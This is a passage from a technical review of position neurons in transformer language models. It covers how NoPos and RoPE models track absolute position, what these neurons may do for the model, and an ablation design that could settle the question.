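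Uniform attention does occur in trained models. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, traces the success of NoPos models to work from 2019, three years before Haviv's paper. In those earlier models, the first attention layer mostly attended to the current token, while the second spread its attention uniformly over the context. Irie explains why such models need more than one layer to use word order. A one-layer model averages the same set of tokens for "a b c" and "b a c", so its output at "c" is identical. A second layer can tell the sequences apart because the first layer's outputs at "a" and "b" depend on which came first. Counting is easier and needs only one layer.

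Another explanation doesn't require a distinctive first token. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that the variance of attention outputs shrinks along the text, even in an untrained network, and that this persists after training. The variance shrinks because averages over more tokens vary less. On its own, though, this would produce position neurons whose firing rate declines gradually, without a sharp cutoff. If a neuron's input has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the neuron fires above 0.1, it fires on 16% of texts at position 100 and 2% at position 400. A sharp cutoff requires something closer to the $1/t$ signal, or combined signals from several neurons.

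Voita and colleagues do not trace their NoPos neurons back to the attention heads that feed them, so the link between those neurons and $1/t$ counting is an inference. One could test it by replacing the first token of each text and checking whether the neurons' thresholds move.

### Absolute position under rotary embeddings

Like a NoPos model, a RoPE model adds no position vectors to the residual stream. Its ability to track absolute position seems to depend on the causal mask. Lequeu and colleagues trained encoders, which have no causal mask, and used linear regression to predict a token's position from the residual stream. The regression explained up to 99% of the variance in position in encoders with learned positional embeddings, but at most 32% in encoders with RoPE.

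The same test could give a misleadingly low result in a decoder, which has the mask. Over 512 positions, a perfect $1/t$ signal identifies every position, yet a straight line fitted to it explains only 9% of the variance. Haviv's nonlinear probe would be better.

Decoders with RoPE carry some information about absolute position. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the causal mask can make attention scores depend on position even in a model with no trained weights and no positional encoding. The effect begins in the second layer. The first token can attend only to itself, while the vectors of later tokens mix in more of the tokens before them. Vectors that mix in more of the same earlier tokens are more similar, so nearby earlier tokens get higher attention scores than distant ones.

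Kim's team then looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged attention scores over 1,000 texts and subtracted the mean score for each distance between tokens. If attention depended only on distance, nothing would remain. From the second layer on, differences of up to about 1 in either direction remained, while the scores themselves typically range from −10 to 10. This result concerns attention scores, and the proof leaves out feed-forward layers. In a 1.5B NoPos model the team trained, the first feed-forward layer appeared to reverse the pattern and the next LayerNorm restored it. The team could not explain this.

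The position signal in the residual stream seems to be weaker in RoPE models. Song and Zhong measured the average effect of position relative to the size of the whole residual stream vector. The ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the text.

Some RoPE models, including Llama and Mistral, begin every input with the same marker, which gives them the distinctive first token that $1/t$ counting requires. Under a causal mask the marker attends only to itself, so its vector does not depend on the text that follows. Ruscio and colleagues found exactly the same vector across eight texts at every layer they checked. RoPE does not prevent a head from spreading its attention evenly, and a head that did so could use that vector to count.

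To test the marker's role, Ruscio's team replaced its embedding with that of a random token in a 3B Llama model. The position signal from the residual stream fell by 40% over the first five tokens. However, they ran this test with the causal mask removed, which let the marker attend to later tokens, so its vector could vary with the text. Replacing the marker's vector at every layer with an average from the middle of the text raised the signal by 28%, which the team attribute to variation introduced by the replacement. They attribute Qwen 2.5's weak residual-stream signal to its modified form of RoPE, but Qwen's lack of an automatic marker could also contribute.

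When the team moved the marker to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, attention heads attended mostly to it there. A neuron that relied on the marker might then count from position 8 instead of from the start of the input.

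## What position neurons do for the model

The OPT and GPT-2 studies mainly examine when position neurons fire, not what effect their firing has. A model can carry information that it makes little use of, so a firing pattern alone doesn't show what a neuron does for the model.

### The key-value memory view

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared each feed-forward neuron to a memory entry. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely, ideally those that tend to follow the pattern.

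Geva's team tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 neurons. To interpret the neurons' output vectors, the team multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the top six layers, the highest-scoring token matched the actual next token in the neuron's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

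Voita and colleagues argue that strong position neurons don't fit this view, because they fire regardless of the text and their output vectors "do not seem to encode meaningful distributions over vocabulary".

The evidence that these neurons fire by position is good, since they keep the same position ranges across domains. Geva's experiment could easily have missed them. It used single sentences, which are too short to activate a neuron that fires only after position 600. If a layer of 4,096 neurons contained ten position neurons, a random sample of ten would include one only about 2% of the time.

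The evidence about outputs is weaker. Voita's team judged the output vectors by inspection and reported no comparison group, although the output vectors of many ordinary neurons look meaningless too. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find themes in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 120 randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons. Only 37% of the tokens fitted a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors.

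The vocabulary scores also measure only a neuron's direct effect on the prediction, but an early neuron may act mainly through later layers. In the 2020 experiment, the match between keys and values was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, and Geva's team suggested that lower layers may not use the same vector space as the output. Gurnee and colleagues apply the vocabulary account only to late layers. In GPT-2 medium, position neurons cluster in the first three layers, while neurons that clearly promote a set of tokens become common only after about halfway through the model.

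Gurnee's team also found a layer-4 neuron in GPT-2 medium that affects attention. When they deleted its positive contribution to the input of one layer-5 head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. This effect would not show up in vocabulary scores. Position neurons might affect attention heads similarly, but the team did not test that.

One finding favours Voita's reading. Over 80% of token detectors in OPT have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them, and the examples from the 66B model include neurons in early layers. Vocabulary scores can therefore be informative in OPT's early layers, at least for neurons that respond to tokens. If position neurons in the same layers lack this pattern, they probably have a different function.

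Position neurons are an exception to the claim that every key matches a textual pattern. The memory equation still holds, because it describes any feed-forward layer. A position neuron's key matches a range of positions, and later layers may use its value.

### Why doesn't the position table do this job?

Gurnee's team point out that position neurons are puzzling in a model with learned positional embeddings, because the embeddings could provide the same output. Suppose a neuron in layer 0 has an activation $a(i)$ that depends only on the position $i$. It adds $a(i)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector. One could therefore delete the neuron and change each row $p_i$ of the position table to

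$$p_i' = p_i + a(i)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

The table would then supply the same vector that the neuron used to add. The only difference is that layer 0's attention heads and other neurons would also receive it. A NoPos model has no table, so the puzzle concerns only models such as GPT-2 and OPT.

Several explanations are possible, and all of them are hypotheses.

**The vector may be useful only after the first attention layer.** *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* provides some causal evidence for this. In the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a 40-token input give 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over heads in layers 4 to 11. When the researchers swapped the position signals of positions 1 and 2, as processed by the first feed-forward layer, attention to the first position fell to 6.2% of its normal level. When they instead swapped the raw position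 embeddings at the same point, attention to the first position stayed at 99% of its normal level.

Later layers therefore depend on how the first feed-forward layer processes the position signal. The processed signal for position 1 has very large values in a few coordinates. If the table already held those values, LayerNorm would shrink the rest of the vector, and the first attention layer would receive less information about the token. However, the experiment tests a whole layer and focuses on one position, so it does not show which neurons are responsible or whether position neurons do the same for other positions.

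**A neuron may need fewer weights than the position embedding table to affect many positions.** Adding a vector of length 1 at 600 positions would mean changing 600 rows of the table, while a neuron needs only one output vector and one set of input weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it would favour the neuron if it also applies to the table. The neuron would also get training signal from every position where it fires, while each row gets it from only one position per text.

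In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) found similar sharing in the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small's input, where only the first few positions have their own latents. But the autoencoder's training penalises using many similar latents, so this doesn't show that the model benefits from sharing. The rows of GPT-2's position embedding table also form a smooth curve even though they are trained separately, so the table may not need much help from sharing.

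A position neuron's output may also depend on the text. Activation frequency doesn't show how strongly a neuron fires, so an OPT neuron that always fires between positions 400 and 600 could still have a large output for some tokens and a small one for others. It would then make a text-dependent change only within that range. A position table cannot do this because it adds the same vector at a given position whatever the token.

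Two other explanations seem less likely. Gurnee's team suggest that neurons for single words act as an "extended" embedding, holding information that the token embeddings lack. GPT-2 small fits 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions, but its 1,024 position vectors mostly occupy three directions, so the position embeddings have plenty of room for more information. The team also suggest that some duplicate neurons are leftovers from early in training, but in Voita's training run oscillatory neurons appeared only after 150,000 batches.

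### Local patterns first, longer contexts later

Voita's team propose that OPT uses position information locally in its early layers, to detect shallow patterns, and more globally in later layers, to use longer contexts and help encode meaning. They base this on finding position neurons in two stages, the first of which also contains the token detectors.

This is evidence about location only, and it is hard to see how the neurons would help with local patterns. To recognise a two-word phrase, a model has to know which token came just before the current one. A neuron that fires throughout a range of 170 positions gives the same on/off signal for almost every pair of neighbouring tokens. The position embeddings distinguish neighbours better than such a neuron does, so early layers could use position locally without much help from position neurons.

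In the second stage, position neurons have weaker patterns, so their firing depends more on the text. This is consistent with later layers combining position with meaning, but also with position information fading as the model prepares its prediction. Voita's team cite earlier work that predicts this loss.

Gemma 2 has a loosely similar division, with latents that track sentences and paragraphs mainly in earlier layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests that a model needs to track its place in a sentence to predict a full stop. This is plausible, but the study does not support it with an ablation, and the suggestion does little to explain how models use absolute position.

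### What ablations have tested

Nandan and colleagues ablated the universal neurons, those that recur across training runs, in their GPT-2 small models. They set the neurons' outputs to zero at each of three training checkpoints and measured how much the loss rose and how much the predicted probabilities changed. Removing the universal neurons, roughly 2,100 per model at the last checkpoint, changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal neurons changed them very little. The paper plots the increases in loss but doesn't give exact figures.

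The comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes the control as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It would be very surprising if a model barely changed after losing that many, so the control group may have been smaller than described.

Ablating universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Position neurons are common there, but so are neurons that respond to single words, and Nandan's team did not separate the two, leaving ablation of one family at a time to future work. Some of the damage may also come from disrupting attention to the first token, since that attention depends on the first feed-forward layer.

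Setting a neuron to zero can also change its average output. If a neuron has an activation of 3 in the first half of the window and 0 in the second, zeroing it removes the position signal and lowers the average by 1.5. Later layers may depend on that average, so the model could get worse even if it never used the position signal.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with RoPE made little use of absolute position when answering questions about relationships between named entities. The researchers inserted spaces to shift the names' positions, then swapped any absolute position codes in the activations for two names. The answers hardly changed. In their example, however, the positions are 131 and 134. Neurons that cover wide ranges would usually respond the same way to both, so the test provides little evidence about them.

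### A tested parallel: counting characters in a line

The causal evidence is much stronger for a related ability. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers found ten features that respond to different ranges of this count. The features come from a separately trained dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so two features are usually active at once. Together the features trace a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions of the residual stream.

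Attention heads compare the character count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word won't fit, the model predicts a line break.

Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the directions that carry the count, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the count signal with the average signal for other lengths. Changing the six dimensions alone altered whether the model broke the line.

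The count measures distance from a line break, not absolute position, and the features are not individual neurons. Attention heads do most of the counting, and five heads in the first layer already give a good estimate. So although the study doesn't show what position neurons do, it shows that a model can use units with overlapping ranges to make a specific decision, and that removing them may affect only one kind of token. An average over all tokens could easily hide such an effect.

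### An ablation that would settle the question

The ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M's second layer would be a good place to start, because together they cover the whole window. Researchers should change all ten at once, since the remaining neurons could compensate for the loss of one. Layer-0 position neurons in GPT-2 small would allow a direct test of the puzzle about the position table. Three changes would separate the main possibilities:

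| Change to the neurons | What it preserves | What it means if the loss does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fix each activation at its average over all positions | The average output, but no position signal | The model does not depend on these neurons' position signal |
| Fix each activation at its average for the current position | The position signal, but no response to the text | The neurons' response to the text does not matter |
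| Delete the neurons and add their average output at each position to the position table | The same position signal, but from the start of the model | The signal does not have to arrive after the first attention layer |

A rise in loss after the table swap shows only that the trained weights depend on receiving the signal later. Further training with the neurons removed would show whether the model could adapt.

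The experiment also needs a fair control, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers a good model. It compared neurons linked to particular languages with the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, and shifted both groups by the same number of standard deviations. For position neurons, the controls should be neurons from the same layer that do not track position.

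Ablations should leave the first token unchanged. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) excludes it because the results would otherwise mainly reflect damage to other tokens' attention to it.

Researchers who ablate position neurons should report the loss separately for different positions and kinds of token. If Voita's proposal is right, ablating position neurons in the early layers should mainly harm predictions that depend on the last few words, such as the end of a common phrase. Ablating those in later layers should do more harm to predictions that depend on text hundreds of tokens earlier.
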